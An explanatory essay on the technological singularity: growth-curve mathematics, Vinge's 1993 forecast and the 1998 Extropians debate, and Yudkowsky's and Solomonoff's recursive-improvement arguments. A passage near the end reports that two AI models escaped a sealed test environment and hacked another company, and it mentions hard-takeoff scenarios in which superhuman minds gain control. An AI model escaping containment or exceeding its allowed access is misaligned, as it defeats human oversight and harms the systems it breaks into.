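# The technological singularity and the assumption of constant rates of change

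## What the singularity meant in the 1990s, and what a constant rate implies

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future period in which technology changes so fast, or so deeply, that the models people now use to understand the world stop working. The mathematician John von Neumann discussed a similar idea in the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term with an essay in 1993. Over the next few years, a small circle of futurists on the internet developed equations and charts for the idea and predicted when the singularity would happen.

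Most arguments for the singularity take a quantity with a long record of growth, such as computer speed or human population, fit a rule to that growth, and extend it into the future. This requires holding something constant, such as the time computers take to double in speed or the amount of research each doubling requires. Some choices of constant give steady growth with no special date, while others, which may fit the past about equally well, give an infinite value on a date that can be calculated.

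### The circle and its word

The circle formed around *Extropy*, a magazine that Max More and Tom Morrow started in 1988. "Extropy" was meant as the opposite of entropy, and More's definition included intelligence, vitality and growth. In their list of frequently asked questions, Extropians described themselves as liking technologies that other people found weird, including life extension, smart drugs, artificial intelligence and cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later). Munafo has kept parts of the list online in *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*.

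People argued about the singularity on the Extropians list, the email list of the Extropy Institute, and on sci.nanotech, an internet discussion group about machines built atom by atom. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, by the economist Robin Hanson, describes a 1998 debate on Vinge's essay that began with written comments and moved to two weeks of open argument on the Extropians list. Personal web pages collected links to the material. Anders Sandberg's page *The Singularity*, part of the Transhuman Page, linked to essays by Vinge, Hanson, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the young writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Sandberg warned readers there that the word had "no clear definition".

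The idea of the singularity had two precursors, both quoted in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity*. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled, in a tribute to von Neumann, a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. A machine that outdid the cleverest human at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, since designing machines is an intellectual activity, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Good called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

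Von Neumann's remark is about the speed of change and doesn't mention thinking machines. Good's argument describes machines that design better machines, but the famous passage doesn't specify how long each round of design takes. If every round takes the same time, the machines improve at a regular pace, but if each round is shorter than the last by a fixed proportion, infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.

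By the late 1990s people on the list were using "singularity" to mean several different things. Moss (1998), in *The Singularity*, asked for help after hearing at least four versions: the point where population appears to become infinite, artificial intelligence that speeds up the making of better computers, a mind that emerges from a network such as the internet, and the horizon past which nobody can predict. Moss doubted the artificial intelligence version, asking why the trend should suddenly change when computers already helped to make better computers. This objection would come up again.

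The philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three claims about the singularity: that technological progress will at some point become almost vertical on a chart (verticality), that minds smarter than human ones will appear (superintelligence), and that people living before that point cannot know what lies beyond it (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to hold all three, and Bostrom asked whether a singularity would still have happened if the first two came true and the third did not. Sandberg divided the meanings differently. In his "transcension", humanity turns into something else entirely. His "prediction horizon" is close to Bostrom's unpredictability, and his "inflexion point" is the moment when progress along a long S-shaped curve stops speeding up and starts to slow down.

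The Extropian FAQ used the word in the last of these ways. Dani Eder and Peter McCluskey, who wrote the answer, began with a feedback loop in which agriculture feeds more people, more people means more brains at work, and the next technology arrives sooner. Limits such as the speed of light must eventually slow this down, so progress must be fastest at some time, and that time is singular because it comes once. They contrasted this with Vinge's horizon, which they expected to move forward as people approached it.

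In 1998 Vinge told his critics that he had used the word for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description has to replace it, and had never meant that anything becomes infinite. He did regard verticality as a plausible side effect of superintelligence. The word kept gaining meanings, and by 2010 Sandberg could list nine. Only some of them depend on the shape of a curve. Verticality and the inflexion point do, so much about them can be settled mathematically, but a prediction horizon could arrive through a single invention during perfectly steady growth.

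### Five growth curves

The table below starts five quantities at 1 and lets each of them reach 2 after ten years. They differ in what stays constant.

| Curve | Rule | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 15 | Year 20 | Year 30 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Adds 1 every ten years | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 11 |
| Logistic | Nearly exponential at first, with a ceiling of 100 | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4.0 | 7.7 | 25 | 92 |
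| Exponential | Doubles every ten years | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 8 | 32 | 1,024 |
| Double exponential | The growth rate doubles every ten years | 1 | 2 | 3.6 | 8 | 128 | 2.1 billion | A number with 308 digits |
| Hyperbolic | The growth rate is proportional to the size | 1 | 2 | 4 | Infinite | – | – | – |

Exponential growth adds the same percentage each year, while linear growth adds the same amount, so its percentage gain keeps falling. A quantity X that grows exponentially satisfies dX/dt = rX, with r constant, so X = X₀eʳᵗ, where X₀ is the starting size. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by r, or roughly 70 divided by the annual percentage growth rate. The computer scientist Ed Felten, in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, gives some everyday examples. A bank balance that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years, and an economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about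 23. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the 1990s it was often quoted as a doubling of computer speed every 18 months, or about 60% growth a year. The formula gives a finite number for every date, however large r is.

In double exponential growth, the percentage growth rate itself grows exponentially. The doubling time keeps shrinking and the values soon become absurdly large. They still stay finite at every date, as in ordinary exponential growth, so the curve becomes vertical only in a loose sense and there is no date at which a singularity occurs.

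That requires something like hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate is proportional to the size of the quantity. The equation is dX/dt = kX², and its solution is X = X₀/(1 − kX₀t). The denominator reaches zero when t equals 1/(kX₀), which for the curve in the table is year 20. Counting doublings makes this easier to see. The first takes ten years. The quantity then grows at twice the percentage rate, so the second doubling takes five years, the third takes two and a half, and so on. These times add up to twenty years, so infinitely many doublings fit into that period. Mathematicians call the point at which the quantity becomes infinite a finite-time singularity.

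Sandberg puts these cases into one equation, dX/dt = gX^φ, where g is a constant and the exponent φ measures how strongly the size of the quantity feeds back into its growth. If φ is below 1, the percentage growth rate declines as X grows, and if φ is 1, growth is exponential. If φ is at all above 1, X reaches infinity on a finite date, which is very sensitive to the exponent. For a quantity that starts at 1 and at first grows fast enough to double in ten years, that date is 14 years away if φ is 2, about 140 if φ is 1.1, and about 1,400 if φ is 1.01. Few historical records are good enough to distinguish an exponent of 1.01, which produces a singularity, from an exponent of 1, which does not. Even feedback slightly stronger than φ = 1 may not produce a singularity. Multiplying the φ = 1 growth rate by the logarithm of X gives a double exponential, while multiplying it by the square of the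 logarithm gives a finite-time singularity. Moravec's equations of 1999, in which computers do the research, are close to this boundary.

Nobody takes the infinite value literally, but people draw opposite lessons from it. Some economists reject any growth model that yields infinite knowledge in finite time, which almost amounts to assuming exponential growth. Sandberg objects that a model can fit the present well and still break down later, as theories of gravity do at the points where their equations give infinity. The astrophysicist Piet Hut argues similarly about physics in *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality* (2017), where he takes a prediction that ends in division by zero as a sign that new regularities will set in before that point. On this reading, a hyperbolic fit can be a sign of a coming change of regime, but it provides very little information about the new regime.

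The logistic curve is the one that levels off at a ceiling, K. Its equation is dX/dt = rX(K − X), and growth looks exponential while X is small compared with K. The largest yearly gains come when X reaches half of K, around year 65 for the curve in the table. The Extropian FAQ places the singularity at this midpoint. There are physical reasons to expect growth to slow eventually. Sandberg points out that even a civilisation spreading at the speed of light can only reach a volume that grows with the cube of time, and any exponential eventually overtakes a cube. It is harder to say whether knowledge has a ceiling, because nobody knows whether the stock of useful facts is finite.

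The slowdown is also hard to predict. In the table, the logistic and exponential curves are both at about 4 in year 20, and in year 30 they are at 7.7 and 8 respectively. An observer with thirty years of slightly noisy data could not tell which curve applied.

### Why an exponential has no knee

Popular accounts of the singularity often place the present at the "knee" of an exponential curve, where a long flat stretch supposedly turns steep. In October 1999, three members of the Extropians list argued over whether this knee exists, in a thread titled *Is lifespan following Moore's Law*. John Clark had written that other technologies might well be exponential like computer chips, only "much further back toward the flatter part of the curve". Emlyn O'Regan (1999) replied that an exponential has no flatter part and looks the same from every point on it.

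When a quantity grows exponentially at a constant rate, any two stretches of its curve of equal length have the same shape and differ only in vertical scale. For example, a quantity that doubles every ten years is 2^(t/10). Ten years later it is 2^((t+10)/10), which equals 2 × 2^(t/10). Moving along the curve by a decade therefore has the same effect as doubling the numbers on the vertical axis.

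Clark (1999) answered that the slopes do differ, and that the difference seemed intrinsic to him. The exponential in the table does get steeper, gaining about 0.07 a year at the start and about 71 a year in year 100, but the gain is 7% of the size on both dates. The point where the slope starts to look steep also depends on the units. If we count transistors in thousands instead of ones, the slope reaches one unit a year about ten doublings, or a century, later, so this point is not a property of the technology.

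Clark had also tried to defend his point by calling Moore's law "geometric", by which he meant a polynomial such as t². Hal Finney (1999) pointed out that a polynomial's doubling time lengthens, while Moore's law as usually stated has a constant one. The square of t, for example, takes about 4 years to double from year 10 and about 41 years to double from year 100. Clark then fell back on a better objection. He wrote that nobody had measured the number of transistors per chip for long enough, or precisely enough, to know whether the curve was polynomial or exponential, and that even knowing this would not show that it would continue. He thought that rising intelligence would speed events up, but he doubted that anyone could predict a date by extrapolating.

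O'Regan, unusually, stated outright the assumption that "the rate of change of the various exponential curves involved is constant". People can adapt to a constant rate, as the computer industry does when it designs products around Moore's law. For O'Regan, the concern is therefore not ever faster change but the thresholds that a steady trend crosses, such as molecular manufacturing or strong artificial intelligence. Each threshold changes human life qualitatively and may start new exponential curves. This view keeps the singularity as an event but gives up the idea that the curve of progress becomes vertical.

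Finney used the same point against the argument from feedback. Exponential growth already involves positive feedback, since each improvement has to speed up the next in proportion just to keep the doubling time constant. So having intelligent machines help build better machines is not enough to produce a singularity; the feedback has to be stronger than proportional. In Finney's example of how it could be, technology and population grow at a rate equal to population times productivity, and productivity rises with population because more people solve problems faster. Growth is then proportional to the square of population, which is the hyperbolic equation. Finney did not dismiss the singularity. He thought growth over the long run of history had been faster than exponential and saw no particular reason for that to stop.

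Kevin Kelly, who writes about technology, later made the missing knee into an objection to the whole idea. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he posted in 2006 and reposted two decades later, he argued that the apparent take-off sits wherever the chart happens to end. The arithmetic bears him out. On an ordinary chart a quantity that doubles every ten years stands at half its final height ten years before the right-hand edge, and at a tenth of it 33 years before. A chart that covers a century will thus show two thirds of a century of near flatness and then a rocket. Extend the chart by fifty years and the old rocket sinks into the flat part while a new one appears at the new edge. Philip Winston drew a set of charts that show this happening in ten-year steps. On a semi-logarithmic chart, where equal distances up the vertical axis stand for equal multiples, the same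 data make a straight line and the take-off disappears. (Kelly wrote "log-log", which is a different chart: there an exponential does not come out straight.)

Kelly concluded that the singularity is a phantom, always near and never here. He is right about exponential growth, but his argument does not apply to hyperbolic growth, because a hyperbola goes to infinity at a fixed date however one draws the chart. Someone who plots the hyperbola in the table up to year 10, and again up to year 15, will calculate both times that it goes to infinity in year 20.

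Much therefore depends on whether anything in the real world grows faster than exponentially. Felten wrote that virtually nothing does. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, disagreed in a comment under the post. He said that world output had grown roughly exponentially since 1950, but that over longer periods almost every measure of human output had grown faster than exponentially, and that population growth had risen from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. He did not expect growth rates to rise forever, but thought the open question was whether they had already stopped rising.

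### What a forecaster can hold constant

The futurists of the 1990s and their successors fixed at least five different things.

- Growth per calendar year. This is O'Regan's assumption, and it gives a plain exponential. Since that curve has no special date, the forecaster has to bring one in from outside, usually by asking when computers will match the brain. The Extropian FAQ did it in a few lines. It put the brain at 10¹⁷ bits per second and the hundred PCs that one engineer's pay would buy in 1998 at 2 × 10¹², a gap of about 50,000. Computing power per dollar had doubled every two years or so since ENIAC, the electronic computer of the 1940s, and sixteen more doublings would close the gap in 32 years. If the doubling time were three years, the same sum would give 48. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, thought that extrapolations of Moore's law beyond 15 years were very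 uncertain, because continued growth would need a new kind of technology.

- Research work per doubling. Here each doubling of computer speed costs a fixed amount of thinking, whoever does it. As long as humans do the thinking at human speed, this is the same as a fixed number of calendar years. If the computers do it, a machine that runs twice as fast gets through two years of work in one, and the calendar time per doubling shrinks. The constant is then in subjective time, meaning time measured by how much thinking a mind does. Clark noticed an odd consequence: to minds that speed up along with events, the singularity might recede like a horizon and never arrive.

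- The growth of the growth rate. A forecaster can accept that doubling times are getting shorter and assume that they shorten at a regular pace. The result is a double exponential, which Ray Kurzweil made famous. It needs more data than a plain exponential does, since one has to measure how fast a rate is changing.

- The link between size and growth rate. This is the constant k in the hyperbolic equation, and Finney's population argument is an example. The growth rate is free to rise as far as it likes, so long as it stays in proportion to the size. Of the five this comes closest to a literal singularity, and it fails as soon as the proportion slips, for instance because richer families choose to have fewer children.

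- The pace within an era. Robin Hanson described the history of the world economy as a few long stretches of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. Growth is steady inside an era and jumps between eras. A forecast of this type depends on when the next jump comes and how large it is, and neither can be read off the curve of the current era; the forecaster has to compare the few jumps that have already happened.

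## Vernor Vinge's forecast of 1993 and the debate of 1998

Vernor Vinge presented his forecast in March 1993, at a symposium sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000 and had published science fiction since 1965; The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Vinge, Vernor* gives his dates as 1944 to 2024. The forecast assumes that computer hardware grows at a constant rate per calendar year, the simplest of the five constants. This assumption supports Vinge's date for the singularity but not the sudden acceleration he expected afterwards, for which he had a separate argument.

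### The argument step by step

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. His reasoning has five steps.

1. Superhuman intelligence could arrive by four routes. Computers could become superhumanly intelligent, large networks could "wake up" together with their users, people could become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists could improve the human brain. (This step doesn't need the steady curve.)
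2. The first three routes depend largely on better hardware, which had followed an "amazingly steady curve" for several decades. (This step is the steady curve.)
3. If the curve continues, superhuman intelligence should appear between 2005 and 2030. (This step needs the steady curve.)
4. Superhuman minds will then speed up progress, because they can run simulations faster than human brains can. (This step doesn't need the steady curve.)
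5. Those minds will create still more intelligent ones, and take less time over it. (This step abandons the steady curve, since the rate of progress now rises.)

Vinge gave the years in the third step in response to the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. To keep his forecast from moving forward with time, Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In notes from 2003, included in the reprint Vinge (2013), *Technological Singularity*, he extended the role of hardware to all four routes by adding that the biological route also depends on better computers, though indirectly.

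To get a date from a growth curve, a forecaster also needs a target. Vinge's target was the computing power of the human brain, but nobody knew how large that was. At a workshop that the computer maker Thinking Machines held in August 1992, a minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Most participants accepted Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. Counted from 1992, that is 2002 to 2032, close to Vinge's window. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, so the largest computers might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion.

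Under exponential growth, such disagreements change a forecast surprisingly little. If computers double in speed every 18 months, they become a thousand times faster in about 15 years and ten billion times faster in about 50. The two minorities disagreed about the brain by a factor of ten million, yet at this rate their dates, 2007 and 2042, are only 35 years apart. The doubling time matters a lot, however. If speed doubles every two years, the later date becomes 2058.

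Vinge didn't extend the curve that far. He thought that if the larger gap was real, the singularity might never happen, because hardware improvement would level off in the early 2000s. Chip design was becoming so complex that further progress required automating more and more of it, and people might be unable to do that without intelligent machines. Continued hardware improvement therefore depended in part on the machine intelligence he was using it to predict. Computers could reach the level of the brain only if the gap was small enough to close before chip design became too hard for people.

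Hardware was also only a precondition. Vinge expected the software to involve many false starts, so that self-aware machines would come after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain, but he did not estimate the delay. He argued that people would continue the work because automation brings such large economic, military and even artistic advantages that a country which banned it would merely let someone else succeed first.

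Vinge argued for the acceleration by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt mostly by natural selection, which tests every variation in the real world. Humans can imagine the results of an action, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that run such simulations much faster than brains would bring a similar jump, and developments that people had expected in a million years might happen within a century.

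This gives a reason to expect faster progress but doesn't establish how much faster. Vinge called the result "an exponential runaway", but his description of minds that create better minds "on a still-shorter time scale" implies faster-than-exponential growth. Like Good, he did not estimate how quickly the intervals shrink.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-level mind that runs very fast, and "strong superhumanity" is a mind qualitatively better than a human one. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of dog life. The hardware curve tracks speed, so on its own it leads at most to weak superhumanity.

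### Which curve to watch, and what keeps it going

Robin Hanson thought conversations about the singularity ranged too widely for anyone to examine the idea critically, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it. Thirteen did, including Bostrom, Sandberg, More and Yudkowsky. I. J. Good, Moravec and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were among those who didn't take part. Vinge replied to all thirteen, and the open discussion on the Extropians list ran from 6 to 20 September 1998.

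Vinge's usual critics doubted that anyone could build a machine equal to a human, but he noticed that the commenters in the 1998 debate most often challenged his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. Several of their comments were about rates of change, however, and two of those are relevant to the hardware curve.

Alexander Chislenko, another member of the circle, thought that futurists habitually chose the wrong curve. They first watched the population explosion, which for a time followed a hyperbolic "law". When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, and when that slowed too, they turned to expansion into space and then to computer memory and speed. Chislenko argued that people naturally pay most attention to whatever is about to peak, because it is the strongest trend of the moment, and all of history then looks like a preparation for it. He recalled calculating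 with his son when the boy would be as big as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years.

Vinge agreed that people do this, but replied that hardware still deserved special attention because of a plausible connection between powerful computers and superhuman intelligence. This is a fair answer to the charge of following fashion, but it makes the forecast depend on that connection, which Chislenko had also questioned. Chislenko wrote that if we can now model the intelligence of a small insect, and in forty years have a million times the memory and speed, we would get only a lot of very fast insects unless design methods also improved.

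Sandberg commented on the forces behind Moore's law: the chip industry's expectations, the spread of computers into new uses, and software that grows to fill the available hardware. Extrapolation suggested that chip components would reach the nanoscale around 2020. If the necessary technology were ready only in 2030, these forces would change during the delay. They might weaken as the industry lowered its expectations and programmers learned to use existing machines more efficiently. Or they might push the industry in another direction, such as large numbers of processors working in parallel, and by 2030 it might no longer want nanoscale chips.

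A turn to parallel processors would break the trend in chip density, but total computing power could keep growing at its old rate, as Vinge's argument requires, if programmers could make use of all the processors. Weaker demand would slow the growth of computing power itself and delay the singularity he forecast.

### Whether faster minds mean faster progress

The other comments on rates concerned what happens after superhuman intelligence arrives. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote that a simple "resistive term" can make any singularity non-singular, and that such a term always exists. He meant that nothing works perfectly, and that glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt any group that tried to take off on its own.

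Whether Benford is right about the mathematics depends on how quickly the resistance grows. The hyperbolic curve that becomes infinite in year 20 has the equation dX/dt = 0.05X². If breakdowns destroy 1% of X every year, the equation becomes dX/dt = 0.05X² − 0.01X, and X still becomes infinite, but in year 22. If the losses grow with the cube of X, the equation might be dX/dt = 0.05X² − 0.0005X³, and X levels off at 100. A resistive term therefore removes the singularity only if it eventually outgrows the feedback, which ordinary glitches may not do.

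Vinge did not dispute the conclusion, since he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He told Peter McCluskey, who wanted to rename the idea "the transcendence", that the false implication of infinity was probably the greatest weakness of the word "singularity". He told Benford that some barriers people regard as immutable may be misconceptions. He also doubted that superhuman minds would keep depending on everyone else, because they would probably soon have their own infrastructure.

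Max More accepted that human-level AI would come but expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly, pointing out that the world already has plenty of human-level intelligence and cognitive scientists have not yet used it to make anyone much smarter. He also doubted that superintelligence would transform the world within weeks, because even a very fast mind would have to wait for the results of experiments, raise money, and work with slower people and organizations. Businesses, for example, had used computers for decades before the gains in productivity became apparent.

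If a research project takes six months of thinking and six months of waiting for experiments, a mind that thinks a million times faster still needs six months to finish it. Further increases in speed save almost no time, so such research can at most double its pace unless the experiments also get faster. The limit is much higher in fields such as mathematics or programming, where there is little to wait for. Vinge answered More on the question of speed by referring him to the evolutionary analogy. He added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

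Hanson made the same point on the list. In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) wrote that most people would accept that our descendants might become superhuman and hard to imagine over a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that this would take decades, followed by a few years of transformation. Hanson took Vinge to mean that faster processors speed up progress, and saw two problems with this. First, progress had sped up enormously over the hundred thousand years before the twentieth century, although the processors involved, human brains, had not become faster. Second, computers had become vastly faster in the twentieth century without much effect on economic growth.

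Finney (1998) replied that many things influence progress and that there was probably a threshold. Primitive simulations make little difference, and in 1998 the world's computers still had little power compared with its brains. If computer power kept growing, it would make up most of the combined total within a few decades. New ideas might then leave the laboratories faster than society could absorb them, with some people rushing ahead and others hanging back, so economic growth might no longer be a good measure of progress.

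Hanson answered that society's capacity to absorb change had been a limit for a long time. He also worked out what Finney's assumption would imply. If computers came to dominate the economy and their total power kept growing at its then-current rate, the economy might double every two years. This growth of about 41% a year would be far faster than any in history, but it would be steady, and Hanson wasn't sure it was fast enough for Vinge's scenario. The exchange points to a gap in the 1993 argument. Steady hardware growth can bring computers up to the level of the brain, but a runaway requires the growth rate itself to rise. Hanson also doubted that the rate would rise, partly because design tasks get harder as designers get smarter.

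### Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's law

Vinge also objected to his own forecast. Since the other commentators had mostly taken human-level AI for granted, he asked More to imagine that it is 2050, nothing unusual has happened, and someone has to write an essay on why this was obvious all along. He thought the likeliest explanation was a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which says that the best possible software improves only in proportion to the logarithm of hardware power.

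Under this rule, every doubling of hardware power adds the same amount to software capability. If each doubling adds one unit and hardware doubles every two years, then after twenty years hardware is about a thousand times as powerful and software has gained ten units. After forty years, hardware is about a million times as powerful and software has gained twenty units. Software improves linearly while hardware improves exponentially, so someone who judged progress by hardware alone would badly overestimate how fast machines were becoming capable.

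The rule would also weaken a feedback loop in which software designs the hardware. If the percentage growth rate of hardware is proportional to the quality of the software, and thus to the logarithm of the hardware, then hardware grows double exponentially but does not reach a singularity in finite time. Software improves exponentially instead of linearly.

Vinge did not claim that the rule was true, and he admitted that he had stated it badly, because he had no way to measure the "effectiveness" of software. He valued it as a guide to what to watch. If the rule held, large software projects would keep failing, and programming would remain a branch of engineering in which people specify exactly what the machine does. If the most powerful systems instead came from unpredictable methods that resembled biology, the singularity was probably coming. He thought that in ten or fifteen years such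 systems might be best described as animals. He argued that people would accept some unpredictability even where lives were at stake, as they always had with working animals.

By 2003 Vinge regarded software complexity as the strongest argument against the singularity and regretted leaving it out of his 1993 essay. In the talk *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) described how bad software could also stop hardware progress. In this scenario, ever larger projects fail spectacularly, customers see no point in buying more powerful machines that nobody can use, and manufacturers slow their schedules. Moore's law then fails without reaching a physical barrier. Data storage and other simple, regular hardware would be the last to stagnate. Vinge imagined historians calling the period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around their retirement homes,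 asking where the singularity was.

This resembles the first of Sandberg's two possibilities, in which the forces behind Moore's law weaken. In 1993 Vinge had treated the steady curve mainly as evidence for his forecast, but by 2007 he was describing it as a result of commercial demand, which would last only as long as software gave people a reason to buy. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future.

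### Vinge's ranking and Hanson's complaint

In the open discussion in *Singularity*, Vinge (1998) sorted possible futures into three groups: no singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff". His 2003 notes define a hard takeoff as one in which superhuman minds gain control within a few hundred hours, and a soft takeoff as one in which the change takes decades or perhaps more than a century.

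He then ranked scenarios by probability, as of the morning of 15 September 1998, though he called it foolish to bet. A very hard takeoff from a network of many small processors came first. No singularity came second, because people never get beyond software engineering and fail to manage complexity, as in Murphy's Counterpoint. Two gentler scenarios tied for third: intelligence amplification, in which computers enhance human minds, and "Metaman", in which people and machines gradually merge into one global organism.

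Vinge gave no percentages, but he ranked a transformation within days and no transformation at all as the two most likely scenarios, ahead of gradual change. The ranking has little to do with the hardware curve, since a steady curve is compatible with every scenario on the list. The top two differ in whether anyone can organize the hardware into something intelligent.

At this point Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to support it, but Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen, and how fast things would change afterwards, were not part of the concept, and Vinge was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them.

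The complaint is fair about the speed of the change and less fair about its date. Vinge supported the date with a trend and a rough target, and he gave a window that could turn out to be wrong. His only support for the speed was the evolutionary analogy, which he repeated when Bostrom and More challenged him. Even if the analogy is right, it describes a jump from one pace to a much faster one, and doesn't explain why the new pace should keep rising or why the transition should take hours instead of decades.

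Michael Lorrey also raised on the list the idea, which Clark shared, that the singularity recedes like a horizon. Vinge agreed that someone who became superhuman might see it that way. But he kept the word "singularity" because he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and he wasn't sure that a person who went through it would still be the same person.

### The 2005–2030 window in December 2026

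Vinge still thought his window reasonable in 2003. The period in his looser phrase, "within thirty years", ended in March 2023, and four years of the window remain.

Some people say the singularity has already begun. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast that we are now "in the singularity". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) noted that he spoke days after OpenAI's technology hacked another company on its own. During a security test, two of OpenAI's models had escaped their sealed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI platform.

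Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter disagreed with Altman in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They wrote that Vinge's definition requires machines to exceed human intelligence and improve themselves, and that today's systems do neither. A model's internal settings are fixed once its training ends, so the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing it. Models help with improvements, for example by generating training data and writing code, but humans start each round. Riemer and Peter also rejected the idea that intelligence can be measured on a single scale, since AI far exceeds people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do.

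Their point about fixed settings is weaker than it looks as an objection to Vinge, because he wrote about minds that create more intelligent successors, and a model can help build its successor without changing itself. The fact that humans still start each round matters more, because Vinge's acceleration begins when superhuman minds drive progress. By 2007, Vinge had defined the singularity as the creation of beings that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". This definition does not require a single ladder of intelligence, and a system that fails at a child's task does not meet it.

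Altman has also stepped back from saying that humanity is already in the singularity. Sanders (2026), in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*, reported that on a podcast released on 6 December he put humanity "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders added that the singularity has no agreed, measurable threshold. Altman also wanted limits on how fast and how far AI systems may improve themselves, because he was not very confident that nothing would go wrong for people. Vinge had argued that competition would defeat any such limits. If the limits held, they could delay the singularity past 2030 even if hardware and software advanced on schedule.

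One part of the 1998 debate looks settled. Murphy's Counterpoint was supposed to apply if programmers kept specifying exactly what their systems do. The leading systems are instead neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text, and Riemer and Peter themselves describe the systems' behaviour as probabilistic. This resembles the symptom that Vinge associated with an approaching singularity, and it counts against his second scenario, in which people never get beyond software engineering. His first scenario, a takeoff within days, has not happened either.

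The economist John Quiggin doubts that the rest of the forecast will follow on time. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) joked that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away, which taken literally would mean 2046. A month later, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) compared a future in which superintelligent agents become real and AI takes over the economy with one in which AI transforms fields such as coding and mathematics but leaves many others largely unchanged. He found the second slightly more plausible but thought that nobody could be sure. The fusion joke repeats Platt's complaint about a date that stays the same distance away. That complaint doesn't apply to Vinge's forecast, which will be wrong if nobody has created a superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030.

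## Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument from computers that design computers

Vinge gave a reason to expect faster progress once superhuman minds exist, but no reason why the pace should keep rising afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave such a reason in 1996, in a few lines of arithmetic. He assumed that each doubling of computer speed takes the same amount of research work, and concluded that once computers do that work, infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

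### Two years, one year, six months

The argument came out of a dispute on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky had written that a smarter being is better at inventing still smarter beings, and "that's why everything goes to infinity". Robin Hanson objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement, and that nobody knew enough to rule this out. On 16 November 1996 Yudkowsky replied that speed would be enough without any gain in smartness. He called his reasoning "recursive Moore's Law".

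1. Computer power doubles every two years while humans design the computers.
2. Two years is how long the work takes at human speed, so computer power really doubles every two subjective years, meaning two years as the designers experience them.
3. Once computers can do the research as well as humans, the designers are computers, and their speed doubles whenever computer power does.

The first doubling after computers match human researchers takes two years. The computers designing the next generation then run twice as fast, so they get through the next two subjective years in one calendar year. The doublings after that take six months, three months, six weeks and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... is four, so computer power becomes infinite four years after computers match human researchers.

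Yudkowsky made the same argument in his 1996 essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which put the singularity in 2021. The philosopher David Chalmers quotes the essay in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010) and notes that the date came from extrapolating hardware trends. In a passage that Hanson copied to the list in 1998, Yudkowsky projected that computers would reach human equivalence around 2035 at the old rate of progress. He called the projection pessimistic because it kept to the old rate even after computers could take over the research. The year 2021 passed without a singularity, which counts against the hardware extrapolation but not against the four-year sum, since the four years begin only when computers can replace human researchers.

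Yudkowsky's argument offers a clever reply to Hanson, since a mind with unlimited subjective time can finish any finite task, however hard it is to get smarter. But the argument assumes that each doubling of chip speed needs no more work than the one before, so Hanson's question also applies to making faster chips.

### Ray Solomonoff's version of 1985

Chalmers credits the argument to Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher who had published a version of it eleven years earlier. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Solomonoff imagined machines joining the few thousand people advancing computer science. The cost of computing was then halving about every four years. Solomonoff expected it to halve every two years once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones. As computing became cheaper, the same money would also buy more artificial researchers.

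He wrote this loop as two equations:

dc/dt = Rx and d(ln x)/dt = Ac.

Here c is the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. At R = 1, a year's budget buys machines equal to the whole human community at the starting price. Setting A to 0.173 makes x double every four years if the size of the community stays constant.

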